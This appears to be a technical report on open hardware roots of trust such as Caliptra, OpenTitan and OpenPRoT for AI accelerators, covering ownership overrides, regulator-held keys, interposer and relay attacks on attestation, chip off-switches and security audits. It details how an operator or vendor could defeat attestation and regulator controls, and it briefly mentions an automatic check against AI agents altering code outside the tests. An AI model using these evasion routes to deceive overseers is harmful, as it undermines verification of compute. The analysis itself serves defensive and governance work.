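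In Caliptra's reference design, an override works only when the ownership record is missing or damaged. The management controller sends the vendor's public keys, and the chip compares their hash with one in its fuses. It then returns a random 48-byte challenge. The reply must contain two signatures, one made with an elliptic-curve key and one with a post-quantum key. If both are valid, the chip burns a fuse, writes an empty record and restarts without an owner.

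The manual describes the management controller as holding the vendor's private keys. Following this literally would be risky if the vendor uses the same keys for many chips, because anyone who stole them from one controller could override all those chips. Signing the challenge at the vendor's own premises would be safer.

Requiring a damaged record does little to stop a determined vendor, because anyone with access to the flash can erase the record. The need for access to the machine is a bigger obstacle, since the vendor has to send its commands to the chip through the operator's management controller or wait until the chip comes back for repair. It can then remove the owner's veto, install its own owner key and start firmware that the real owner refused to sign, but it can't recover the owner's private keys or revive the old record.

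The owner could detect an override by attestation, but it has to check more than the code key. After an override, the vendor could reinstall the owner's public code key, since DOT_INSTALL needs no signature, and the accelerator would then report the right code key. But it would be in the Volatile state, because locking it with the owner's locking key requires that key's private half. The higher fuse count is also permanent evidence of the override, but the status reply in Caliptra's recovery protocol is unsigned, so a remote owner can't rely on that reply alone.

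Hillier and Zhang suggest that vendors could let an owner disable the override when installing its locking key. Vendors don't have to offer this option, and the specification's lock command has no field for it. If an owner disabled the override and then lost both its locking key and its means of recovery, nobody could return the accelerator to service.

Letting the owner disable the override also weakens the defence against whoever installs a key first. If an interceptor locked the chip in transit and disabled the override, the vendor could no longer recover the chip. A safer version would let the owner disable the override only after a check that the interceptor couldn't pass, but that would bring back some of the signed authorisation the design was meant to avoid.

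Even with the override disabled, a distrusted vendor would have other ways to change the owner. In Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1, the integrator decides how to create the chip secret that protects the ownership record. An integrator that kept a copy of the secret could compute Kₙ and write a valid record with its own keys, without burning a fuse. The integrator also adapts the MCU's boot code, which specifies the owner key Caliptra should expect. Caliptra's command list includes another recovery request, which creates a new record after checking the vendor's key hash, also without burning a fuse. An owner should ask the integrator who chooses the keys in that record.

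### A chip can change owner and keep its certificates

Ownership determines which firmware an accelerator runs, but it doesn't certify that the accelerator is genuine. A thief can own a real chip, and a software emulator can claim to have any owner key. The owner key appears in the FMC alias certificate, but installing a code key and a locking key doesn't link that certificate to a root key the verifier trusts. The new owner therefore has to enrol the chip separately, as the Open Compute Project's draft on provisioning describes.

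This separation can cause a problem at resale because a change of owner on Caliptra, unlike an OpenTitan transfer, leaves the chip's LDevID unchanged. If the cloud company had certified that key, its certificate would still match after the university took over. Hillier and Zhang's procedure for retiring a chip erases the code key and the locking key but doesn't cover certificates.

Until the company revoked its certificate, the university, or a thief who stole the accelerator in transit, could pass it off to the company's verifiers as one of the company's own. Verifiers that also checked the owner key and the ownership state would detect the change. The company should revoke the certificate when it unlocks the accelerator. The university should burn new field entropy, if any slots are left, before it signs its own certificate.

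## Could a regulator hold one of these keys while the operator holds the chip?

A regulator could hold several of these keys for an accelerator that someone else runs, with little or no change to Caliptra's design. One key would let the regulator identify the chip, and others would let it veto new firmware or a change of owner. All of them depend on the operator's cooperation. The operator controls the accelerator's power, its network connection and the room it is in, so the regulator can't force the accelerator to respond.

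### When the buyer is the one under inspection

OpenTitan and Caliptra help a buyer depend less on the chip vendor. A buyer that signs its own certificates wants them to be accurate, because a fake chip would harm the buyer itself. But a regulator may want to check the buyer. For example, an operator that has promised to report every large training run might prefer that the regulator not count some of its accelerators.

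Several assumptions in the specifications fail when the operator holds the chip. For example, CHIPS Alliance's defence against a copied UDS works only if the attacker can neither fully impersonate the chip during enrolment nor extract its field entropy later. The operator runs the building where enrolment takes place and can keep the chip on a laboratory bench for years. Hillier and Zhang also trust whatever sends a new chip its first ownership commands, such as the server board's management controller, which belongs to the operator.

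An operator that has the chip but not its private keys still can't forge a report. It can only try to extract the keys, pass the regulator's challenge to a different chip, or not respond.

### The tenant's key and the owner's key

Hillier and Zhang's specification splits the keys to a leased device between tenant and owner, an arrangement a regulator could also use. The tenant holds the code key and so has a say over the firmware, while the owner holds the locking key and can take the device back. Hillier and Zhang describe this arrangement as under early discussion and don't mention regulators, so applying it to a regulator goes beyond their specification.

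Giving a regulator the locking key would also change who has the machine. In a lease, the party with that key owns the hardware and has physical access to it. A regulator would be off-site, while the operator would have both the code key and the hardware.

The table compares this role with three others. Only the first is directly supported by a specification, the Open Compute Project's draft, which lets several PKI owners certify one chip. The other three are inferred from how the keys work.

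| Regulator's role | What it could prove | What it could block | What the operator could undo | What the vendor could override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra PKI owner | An enrolled chip signed this report | Nothing on the chip | Make some certificates stop matching | Little after enrolment, unless it has the chip's secrets |
| Co-signer of firmware | The chip started approved firmware | New firmware | Stay on an old approved version | Clear the owner's keys, given access to the chip |
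| Holder of the locking key | The agreed code key is still in force | A new code key, or release for resale | Damage the ownership record, which stops a normal start | The same |
| Full device owner | All of the above, if it also certifies the chip | New firmware and changes of owner | Stay on an old version or damage the record | The same |

None of these keys controls the AI software that runs on the accelerator. A regulator that wanted to limit training would first need firmware that measures training. It could then use its key to keep that firmware in place.

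Co-signing is hard to arrange because Caliptra checks one vendor signature and one owner signature, and treats extra keys on either side as alternatives. The owner's fused hash covers a list of keys, any one of which is enough. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, the vendor's side has 16 slots for key hashes, and the boot code normally uses the first one that works. A regulator's key in one of those slots could replace the vendor's signature but wouldn't add to it. The operator might be able to choose between the two, because a setting on a hardware pin makes the boot code skip to the next working slot.

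The regulator and operator could share control of the code key to require both signatures. Hillier and Zhang assume that a signing service can handle agreement between several parties on which firmware the code key signs. They also consider a third layer of signatures for tenants, but leave it out of this version. With a shared key, the regulator could refuse a new firmware version, but the operator could keep loading the old one, which is already signed.

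A new chip accepts the first locking key it receives, so an operator could install its own key and tell the regulator it had not. The regulator would have to check the locking key in the attestation report, and it could refuse to certify any chip whose report showed the wrong key.

Once the regulator's key is in place, the operator can't change its code key or release the chip without the regulator's permission, but it can still sign any firmware the vendor has signed. For the lease, Hillier and Zhang also require the vendor to sign the firmware component that handles ownership commands, and that condition matters even more here. Without it, the operator could presumably use its code key to run a component that ignored the locking key. The regulator would therefore depend on the vendor to prevent this.

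As full device owner, a regulator would hold both the owner key and the unlock key. OpenTitan also allows a more flexible arrangement, in which the regulator could keep the owner key, list the operator's application key in the chip's configuration and select the Self update mode. In that mode, according to OpenTitan, the unlock key permits only operations that leave the owner unchanged, so the regulator could give that key to the operator. But the regulator would have to approve every configuration change, so even urgent changes would have to wait for a government office to sign them.

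The vendor's override threatens every role except that of PKI owner. If the vendor and operator worked together, they could damage the ownership record and then clear the regulator's keys. But CHIPS Alliance makes the fuse for the vendor's recovery key optional, and leaving it blank permanently disables the override. A regulator could insist on blank fuses, but it would then need a backup of every chip's ownership record, because there would be no other way to recover a chip that lost its record. Blank fuses also don't help against an integrator that has kept a copy of the secret protecting the record.

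### A thousand accelerators

Suppose an inspector attends the delivery of 1,000 accelerators with Caliptra. The operator burns two of the four field-entropy slots in each and installs its code key. The inspector then uses its own root to certify three keys per chip (the IDevID, the LDevID and the FMC alias key), for a total of 3,000 certificates.

Some months later, 30 accelerators break and go back to the vendor, which replaces 10 and repairs 20. The 10 replacements have new secrets, so the old certificates don't match them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend disposing of failed devices verifiably, for example by having a trusted facility destroy them. If that isn't done, the inspector should at least revoke the 30 old certificates, since the vendor might refurbish the chips.

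The 20 repaired accelerators come back with their fuses unchanged. Even if the vendor cleared the operator's key, all 60 certificates match again once the operator reinstalls that key and the same firmware. But someone could have read the fuses during the repair, so the inspector asks the operator to burn the two remaining entropy slots, which changes the LDevID and, with it, the FMC alias key. That leaves these chips with no slots to burn after another repair.

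Next, the operator sells 200 of the accelerators that never broke. The buyer installs its own code key, which changes the FMC alias key, and burns the two free entropy slots, which changes the LDevID. Only the IDevID certificate still matches. The inspector can use it to recognise the accelerators after the sale, provided the buyer lets them respond. A regulator with the locking key would have known about the sale in advance, because it would have had to sign 200 unlock challenges.

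Finally, the operator updates Caliptra's first firmware stage on the 790 accelerators it still has from the delivery. Each accelerator then derives a new FMC alias key.

| Original certificates that still match | IDevID | LDevID | FMC alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| On delivery | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the repairs | 990 | 970 | 970 |
| After the resale | 990 | 770 | 770 |
| After the firmware update | 990 | 770 | 0 |

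Of the 3,000 certificates, 1,760 still match. The inspector would have to sign at least 1,240 new ones to get back to three matching certificates for every accelerator.

The certificates that last longest reveal the least about what has happened to a chip. An IDevID certificate is useful for keeping a register of accelerators, while an FMC alias certificate is more useful for detecting changes. But if the operator had updated only the accelerator's other firmware, all three certificates would still have matched, and the inspector would have had to notice the change in the reported hashes.

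The operator can also silence the alarm by restoring the old firmware, unless the inspector has revoked the certificates.

### What possession gives the operator

An operator with a laboratory could attack the chip in ways that the specifications don't try to prevent. Hillier and Zhang leave physical attacks out of scope. Caliptra's threat model includes attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its operation, but CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures rather than requiring them, and the model excludes attacks that open the chip's package. Excluding such attacks is sensible for a company guarding its own data centre, but when a regulator holds the key, the attacker may be the company it is inspecting.

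*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes an older processor flaw that an attacker could exploit with software alone to extract secrets and forge attestation reports. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsement by organisations to mitigate physical attacks on the protected environments in server processors. An organisation can sensibly endorse machines in its own custody because it decides who gets near them, but a regulator would be endorsing machines in the custody of the party it distrusts.

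If an operator extracted one accelerator's keys, it could use software to impersonate that accelerator. The other 999 have different secrets, so the operator would have to repeat at least part of the work on each. How much this helps depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. Aarne and Petrie point out that evading rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, whereas copying a powerful model out of the protected hardware might take only one.

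One proposal is a register of who controls each device, with random on-site inspections for signs of tampering. These inspections are more likely to catch widespread tampering than a single altered device. If the operator has tampered with 20 of its 1,000 accelerators and the inspector examines 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 20 is about 88%. If the operator has tampered with only one, the chance of picking it is 10%. Both figures assume that the inspector always recognises tampering.

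Aarne and Petrie would also have devices log when they are switched on and off, so that the operator has to explain any gaps. Tamper-resistant cameras could watch the racks between visits.

An operator can also leave its chips intact and mislead the regulator about where they are. The regulator's challenge arrives over the operator's network, and the operator can forward it to a genuine accelerator anywhere. Certificates for individual chips limit this, because a different chip can't sign with the enrolled chip's key. But they don't show where the enrolled chip is, or that it is doing the work in question. An operator could keep 1,000 enrolled accelerators answering challenges in one hall and train a model on others that the regulator has never seen.

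Reply times can help verify a chip's location. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds of the request must come from a device at most 200 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that a compliant chip nearby could supply such a reply for a chip somewhere else, so it adds a fingerprint based on small delays inside the GPU that differ from one chip to the next. The fingerprint needs no vendor keys and works on rented GPUs that don't offer attestation. But a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test, so the method suits operators that are willing to cooperate.

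*Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the attestation of a customer's virtual machine to startup measurements anchored by the cloud provider. The customer can confirm that its work runs in the provider's data centre, even if the software that manages the virtual machines is hostile. The security analysis covers software attacks. More importantly for a regulator, the provider that anchors the measurements is also the operator under inspection.

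The regulator's position is worst if the vendor and the operator answer to the same government. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that nothing in the design of attestation stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid reports for a fake device. Enrolling chips in person makes this harder but wouldn't reveal that the vendor had copied a chip's secret at the factory.

### Who should hold the keys?

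Recent policy papers mostly discuss hardware that would do more than Caliptra does. Aarne and Petrie assume a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip that could report on the chip's work or enforce rules about it. They name OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising open designs to build on. In their basic scheme for enforced rules, the factory installs the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, and every approver must sign before a rule can change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, from the same series, describes a similar scheme in which updates require enough signatures from parties named in advance.

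A veto over new rules becomes an off-switch only when permission expires. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each update might last three months, after which the chip locks down or falls back to a restrictive set of rules. Expiry keeps operators from staying on old firmware, which Caliptra's signatures alone can't prevent. But it also means one approver could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, because disabling everyone else's would add to the advantage it already had.

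Their remedy is to let fewer approvers extend the existing rules, but it is hard to choose how many to require. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three are needed, any two could extract concessions from the third by threatening to refuse.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence to operate an individual chip should need a signature from only one of several major states. With five such states, a chip would stop only if all five refused to sign, whereas requiring all five signatures would let any one state stop it.

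The argument for giving outsiders this power is that some chips end up where no one can inspect them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues that companies often deploy high-performance chips with little oversight, and that a switch inside the chip would guard better against theft and diversion. It proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator and suggests that a chip might need several parties' consent to run. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need under 400 million, a small part of a large accelerator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a global "pause button" on AI development, also supports chip licensing and calls for work on it to begin before more ambitious hardware is ready.

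The main objection is political. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an authority that could disable chips remotely would become a single point of geopolitical leverage, which many states would reject. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also argues that the main obstacle is adoption rather than technology. It argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones, and that governments with export controls would gain a more precise tool than an embargo. Those reasons apply to countries that make or control chips, but they offer little to a country that imports accelerators and fears losing them in a dispute.

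Some papers propose limiting the vendor's power as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that a treaty would have to prevent the chip's designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware, and that this appears to require a secure way to revoke keys. Caliptra's revocation is built to replace a stolen vendor key with another vendor key, not to be used against the vendor. The boot code needs at least one working vendor key, and under CHIPS Alliance's design, vendor-signed firmware burns the fuses that revoke the others.

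A regulator that only certified chips would avoid much of this dispute. Aarne and Petrie argue that verification alone gives governments no new direct means of restricting anyone, because the user knows what is being proved and can refuse. A regulator's certificate works the same way. A law could still forbid data centres to run uncertified accelerators, and revoking a certificate would then have much the same effect as an off switch. But the operator could challenge the revocation in court while the machine kept running.

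Certificates alone are weakest when chips disappear. If an operator reported that 50 of its 1,000 accelerators were lost in transit, the regulator couldn't tell an accident from a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing operating licences to the missing chips, which would make them useless to whoever had them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) credits the original idea behind their proposals to David Dalrymple. Under that idea, tamper-proof chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves, so no authority would need to track who owned them or where they were. The paper concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, technically and politically, in early versions of the technology.

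## Can a separate open chip vouch for a closed accelerator?

An open security chip on the same board can check the firmware in a closed accelerator's flash memory. It can also collect the accelerator's signed measurements and add its own signature, but it can't verify that they are true. Regulators may still want a separate chip, because no vendor has named an accelerator on sale that contains OpenTitan or Caliptra, and neither design can be added to an accelerator after manufacture.

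### From reset to a signed report

Engineers call a security chip of this kind a platform root of trust. It verifies the firmware of a server's other components before releasing them from reset, a state in which a chip has power but runs no code (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, *MJOLNIR*, 2026).

OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for these security chips, supports two ways to connect a security chip to another chip's flash memory. In the preferred layout, the board has two flash chips and an electronic switch. The security chip uses the switch to select which flash the other chip reads, and it can read both itself. In the alternative layout, the security chip sits between the other chip and a single flash chip with twice the usual capacity. It lets reads through, intercepts writes and hides half of the memory, which leaves room for an old and a new firmware version.

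With either layout, an accelerator could start like this:

1. The open chip verifies its own firmware and holds the accelerator in reset.
2. It reads the accelerator's flash and compares the firmware with a list of approved versions.
3. If the firmware is on the list, the open chip gives the accelerator access to the flash and releases it from reset. The accelerator's closed boot code then makes its own signature check.
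4. The open chip sends the accelerator a nonce over SPDM, the standard attestation protocol, and receives its certificate chain and signed measurements.
5. It checks the certificates, signature and nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values.
6. When a remote verifier sends a nonce, the open chip signs a combined report on its own firmware and on the accelerator.

The accelerator already checks its vendor's signature, so step 2 mainly adds a veto. A regulator could leave a vendor-signed version off the list, and the accelerator would stay in reset. But an accelerator's flash may not contain all its firmware. On the H100, NVIDIA's driver supplies the program for the GPU's management processor from the host computer, so the open chip would have to rely on the GPU's own measurements of that program.

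The nonce in step 6 shows only that the open chip's signature is recent. To show that the accelerator's measurements are also recent, the open chip could forward the remote verifier's nonce to the accelerator and return the accelerator's signed answer unchanged. A regulator should ask for this because it could then check both signatures itself.

Because the open chip is on the same board, it can also put the accelerator back into reset and confirm that the SPDM replies stop. A regulator can't run this test reliably across the operator's network.

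### What the open chip can't see

The flash check shows which firmware the open chip made available, but it can't confirm that the accelerator ran it. As with Caliptra in passive mode, the vendor's boot code could falsely report the hash of the approved firmware while running a different program, in this case one hidden inside the accelerator, and the open chip would not detect it.

The open chip also relies on the vendor to establish which accelerator it is communicating with. OpenPRoT can enrol an owner's certificate, but one of its checks is that the manufacturer's certificate chain is valid, so the owner still has to trust the vendor first.

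The accelerator must also support this kind of enrolment. According to CHIPS Alliance, the newer enrolment commands are currently sent as vendor-defined SPDM messages, and the Open Compute Project expects them to become part of SPDM 1.5.

The open chip is more useful for detecting changes. It can record an accelerator's certificate and measurements on the day of an inspection and report any later difference, even if the vendor publishes no reference values. This would reveal an unannounced firmware update, though not a hidden program that was there from the start.

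### Attacks on the wires

The open chip and the accelerator communicate over wires on the circuit board, which anyone with physical access to the server can reach. An attacker can attach an interposer, a small device that can change the data passing through a connection. If the open chip reads the flash and approves the firmware, an interposer on the accelerator's side of the connection could still supply different firmware when the accelerator then reads the flash. The accelerator's secure boot should reject unsigned firmware, but it might accept an old vendor-signed version with a known flaw.

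An interposer can't alter a signed SPDM response without breaking the signature. It could still forward the request to another genuine accelerator and defeat the reset test by monitoring the reset wire and stopping its replies at the right moments. Certificates for individual accelerators limit this attack, as they do when challenges are sent over the operator's network.

The Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance gives this weakness as a reason to put the root of trust inside the chip. It argues that a physical attacker "with reasonable skill" can bypass the detection capabilities of a separate root of trust, for example with an interposer on the flash connection. One inside the accelerator would be much harder to defeat.

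This argument covers detecting bad firmware, not updating firmware or restoring a damaged copy. According to the specification, someone with physical access can easily block updates and recovery wherever the circuit that handles them is located, so moving those functions to a separate chip doesn't weaken security. In passive mode, Caliptra therefore leaves updates and recovery to a security chip on the board.

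The argument matters most to a regulator, since the operator under inspection has the board.

Confidential computing, in which a chip protects a customer's data even from the machine's operator, raises the same problem. The Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* says that separate roots of trust on motherboards have made up for inconsistent security inside the main chips, but that confidential computing requires each chip or package to prove that it is trustworthy.

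Encrypting the connection could stop an interposer. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* describes Microsoft's Project Kirkland, an open-source effort to secure the link between a processor's root of trust and a separate chip that stores keys and measurements. For the same approach to work with a closed accelerator, its vendor would have to cooperate, because the accelerator would need to hold a key for its end of the link.

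### The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview of a 2025 proposal commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes protecting the wires and relying less on what the accelerator reports about itself. Each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie describe. Ideally, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this open processor.

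The main reason to use a separate processor is trust. It can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, so outsiders can audit it more easily, and its designers can publish the source code without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. The overview suggests extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, because early versions should use existing technology wherever possible and fit existing accelerators.

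*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says the guarantee processor should ideally be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU. That would take about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power. The small processors in OpenTitan and Caliptra are far too slow for this. They could more plausibly provide the keys, secure boot and signatures while faster hardware did the checking.

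The paper calls a component on the accelerator's main data path an interlock. An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box because it observes the traffic directly instead of relying on the accelerator's own reports. It can also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure so that only approved accelerators can read it.

Encryption becomes more expensive closer to the accelerator's core. The paper assumes about 75 operations for each byte and compares the total with the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second:

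share = bandwidth × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Connection | Bytes per second | Approximate share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the host and wider network | 128 billion | 0.5% |
| NVLink, between nearby GPUs | 900 billion | 3% |
| The GPU's own main memory | 3,000 billion | 11% |

The cheapest place for an interlock is therefore the connection to the wider network, where a server already has a network card. The paper favours replacing or reprogramming this card, and notes that Amazon already uses its own network cards with NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. But a network card doesn't carry the NVLink traffic between the 72 GPUs in such a rack, so an interlock there would miss much of the data they exchange.

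A plug-in guarantee processor could also read the accelerator's memory directly. However, a sophisticated attacker might falsify the data in transit, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks such reads by other companies' devices. Power measurements are harder to falsify without changing the hardware, and a prototype already uses them, but they give only a rough indication of the accelerator's work.

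### Opening the processor already inside

A more ambitious part of the proposal is to encourage vendors to publish modules they already have, such as NVIDIA's GPU System Processor, the management processor whose firmware the driver supplies on the H100. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites a description of this processor as having full access to the whole GPU, including the memory controllers. It is on the same piece of silicon as the computing units, so an attacker can't easily place an interposer between them.

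A separate chip can only compare the accelerator's firmware with a list of hashes, but an inspector could judge the firmware itself if its source code were published. The inspector would still have to trust the closed boot code and security processors that load and measure it. The paper also acknowledges that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor. NVIDIA would also have to sign any change to the firmware.

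### How much the enclosure protects

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one also erases the keys or permanently disables the accelerator. Tamper evidence is enough for verification if inspectors can visit, because it makes secret tampering with many devices hard. A regulator that wants to enforce a rule about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an operator willing to be caught could otherwise open it and keep using the accelerator.

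An enclosure can surround one chip, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. However, a break-in exposes more accelerators, and one failed part may force someone to open the enclosure for repairs. Any enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per GPU.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* found four products with the highest physical-security rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report of anyone breaking them. But researchers have broken an older IBM device of the same type, and the paper says governments can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. It could not estimate how much it would cost them to defeat each additional device.

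The overview adds that early versions may have to accept weaker security and check simpler rules. Very strong physical security could take several years to develop. If major governments already trust one another enough to rely on simpler inspections, the system may be unnecessary.

### OpenPRoT in 2026

Open firmware for platform roots of trust is older than OpenPRoT. The server firmware maker AMI gave its Tektagon OpenEdition code to the Open Compute Project in October 2022 (AMI, 2022). CHIPS Alliance launched OpenPRoT at the Open Compute Project's October 2025 summit. ABI Research describes OpenPRoT as an AMD-driven layer above Caliptra for servers and accelerators.

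By June 2026, OpenPRoT's specification had reached version 0.5 but was still labelled "Work in Progress". It lists accelerators among the devices that OpenPRoT firmware should be able to verify, and allows plug-ins to interpret reports in vendors' own formats. But the detailed sections on the verifier, report contents and the use of SPDM contained only "TODO", and the sections on protecting firmware and recovering from damage were marked "TBD". Support for chips that receive their firmware directly, without their own flash, was also still to come, although Caliptra's subsystem mode starts chips this way.

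The specification is unfinished, but working code exists. MacDonald and colleagues scanned 56 files of OpenPRoT's platform services, about 7,800 lines. An inspector could read that much code fairly quickly, but it is only part of what the security chip depends on.

OpenPRoT is firmware that may run on a closed chip. The project prefers open silicon but accepts other hardware, and it relies on the hardware vendor to create and protect keys. A separate guide, *OpenPRoT*, lists chips from ASPEED, a maker of server-management chips, as hardware targets. A regulator would need to inspect the chip's circuit as well as the firmware. Otherwise, the regulator might only be adding a second closed root of trust beside the first.

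No accelerator server on sale can yet be confidently identified as having an open platform root of trust. The closest public lead is a server that the manufacturer Inventec built around NVIDIA's GB200. According to Electronics Media's *Axiado and Inventec Showcase AI-Driven Platform Security and Autonomous System Management*, Inventec and Axiado planned to demonstrate it in 2025 with Axiado's security and management card. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in the card's chip family, but the announcement doesn't describe the card as open or as using Caliptra. Google's planned OpenTitan deployment is another lead, but Google hasn't named the servers.

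### Inside the accelerator or beside it

| | Open block inside the accelerator | Open chip beside the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A small area of silicon, plus the vendor's design work | An extra chip, board changes and possibly extra flash; more for an interlock or enclosure |
| Retrofit | Impossible | Possible, especially on a replaceable card |
| Resistance to tampering | An attacker has to get at signals inside the package | An attacker can reach the wires unless an enclosure covers them |
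| Dependence on the vendor | The vendor must include the block and connect it honestly | The vendor's closed code and certificate remain behind the accelerator's report |

A separate chip is easiest to add on a Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in card that manages a server. An operator can replace this card without replacing the motherboard. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that NVL72 uses a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. But the card isn't on the accelerator's main data path, so an attacker can falsify its readings more easily. It also may not have access to the accelerator's flash and reset wires, particularly if they are on a module that the vendor builds. Some H100 boards already have NVIDIA's own closed controller where an open one would be most useful.

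As a rough guide, the paper suggests that AI developers might tolerate cost increases of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulation and 20% with strong political support. Adding only a small security chip to an expensive accelerator should keep the increase within 1–2%, but adding a custom enclosure might not.

The stronger argument for a separate chip is the time it would take to replace existing accelerators. The paper estimates that vendors would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading accelerators, and that older models would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. During that period, a regulator could use separate open chips to detect firmware changes while requiring new accelerators to include an open root of trust that controls their boot.

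## What has public scrutiny of these designs found?

Reviewers have found dozens of security bugs in the published code of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. At least one of these bugs is in boot code that nobody can patch in a finished chip, and the bug could let an accelerator run altered firmware while attesting that it is running the original. Many of the reviewers had ties to the companies behind the projects, so the results are better evidence of what experts can find in open code than of how many outsiders read it.

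### Audits, proofs and certificates

In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine version 0.9 of Caliptra. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the boot code and firmware. In *Caliptra Security Assessment*, Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) reported 26 findings and rated two as high risk, five as medium, six as low and 13 as informational.

One high-risk flaw was in the boot code that verifies firmware. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and a malicious component could interfere with it to make Caliptra verify a clean image but load a different one. The other was in the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a service that derives keys for other parts of the chip. After Caliptra had certified a key, one command could change how Caliptra derived it, so the signature on an attestation report might not match the certificate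 sent with it.

NCC Group's *Public Report*, which announced the audit, calls all 26 findings vulnerabilities, but Kisliakov and colleagues say the informational findings don't describe current vulnerabilities. They also say in their summary that the Caliptra team fixed everything, but their table lists 25 findings as fixed and one as an accepted risk.

The audit did not cover all of Caliptra's design. The firmware is in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors except in blocks marked "unsafe". The code had hundreds of these blocks, and the consultants ran out of time to review them all. They also read parts of the RTL, although it was outside the formal scope.

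The consultants also criticised Caliptra's defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip at a precise moment to make it skip an instruction or misread a value. Caliptra relied on checks and random delays in software, which developers had to add function by function, and they had missed some critical functions. The consultants recommended hardware sensors instead, because someone who holds the chip can keep trying until a fault works. An operator under inspection would hold the chip and could do this.

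CHIPS Alliance (2025) states that outside audits have covered Caliptra's RTL, boot code and firmware. Bryankel does not name the outside firms that formally verify Caliptra or the properties they proved. A proof rules out only violations of the stated property, so an inspector would need a list of those properties to know what the proofs cover.

CHIPS Alliance also describes Caliptra as "CAVP ready and CMVP capable". CAVP and CMVP are American government programmes that validate cryptographic algorithms and complete cryptographic modules, respectively. The wording suggests that Caliptra's designers have prepared for validation, but it doesn't mean that a particular accelerator has a certificate.

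Some of the public evidence on OpenTitan comes from academic research. *SYNFI* (2022) analysed the effects of injected faults on the design before manufacture. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) classified 52.9% of the bugs found in OpenTitan over the period it studied as security bugs. A high share is to be expected in a security chip, since many of its ordinary functions protect something. Developers fixed the security bugs faster than the functional ones, and most fixes changed a single file and at most 30 lines.

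Neither paper is a certification, and Fraunhofer AISEC is still evaluating the finished chip. A buyer who needs certification can ask Google or Nuvoton which certificates the chip has.

### A search by AI agents

The largest published search covers all three projects. MacDonald and colleagues built MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents in which language models read code, question one another's conclusions and run tests. A scan works as follows:

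1. One agent surveys the project and summarises its design, including countermeasures that look like mistakes. For example, OpenTitan stores "true" and "false" as the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that one flipped bit can't change one into the other.
2. Other agents each read one source file and report suspected bugs.
3. A further agent merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewing agent rejects suspicions that the code doesn't support.
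4. For each remaining finding, an agent writes a test that tries to trigger the bug. An automatic check rejects the claimed proof if the agent changed anything except test code.
5. The reviewing agent examines the test and its output. It keeps a finding open if the test failed only because the simulator could not reproduce the conditions.

The tests ran on software models of the hardware, stand-ins for missing components, or simulated parts of the circuit, and none ran on a real chip.

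MacDonald and colleagues then asked the projects' maintainers which findings were genuine.

| Target | Language | Lines of code | Findings confirmed | Findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | Rust | 12,500 | 37, in nine scans | 2 |
| Caliptra MCU boot code and protocols | Rust | 12,800 | 9 | 1 |
| Caliptra DPE | Rust | 14,300 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan ROM extension | C | 1,300 | 3 | 0 |
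| OpenTitan Earl Grey, top level | SystemVerilog (RTL) | 23,500 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenPRoT platform services | Rust | 7,800 | 10 | 1 |

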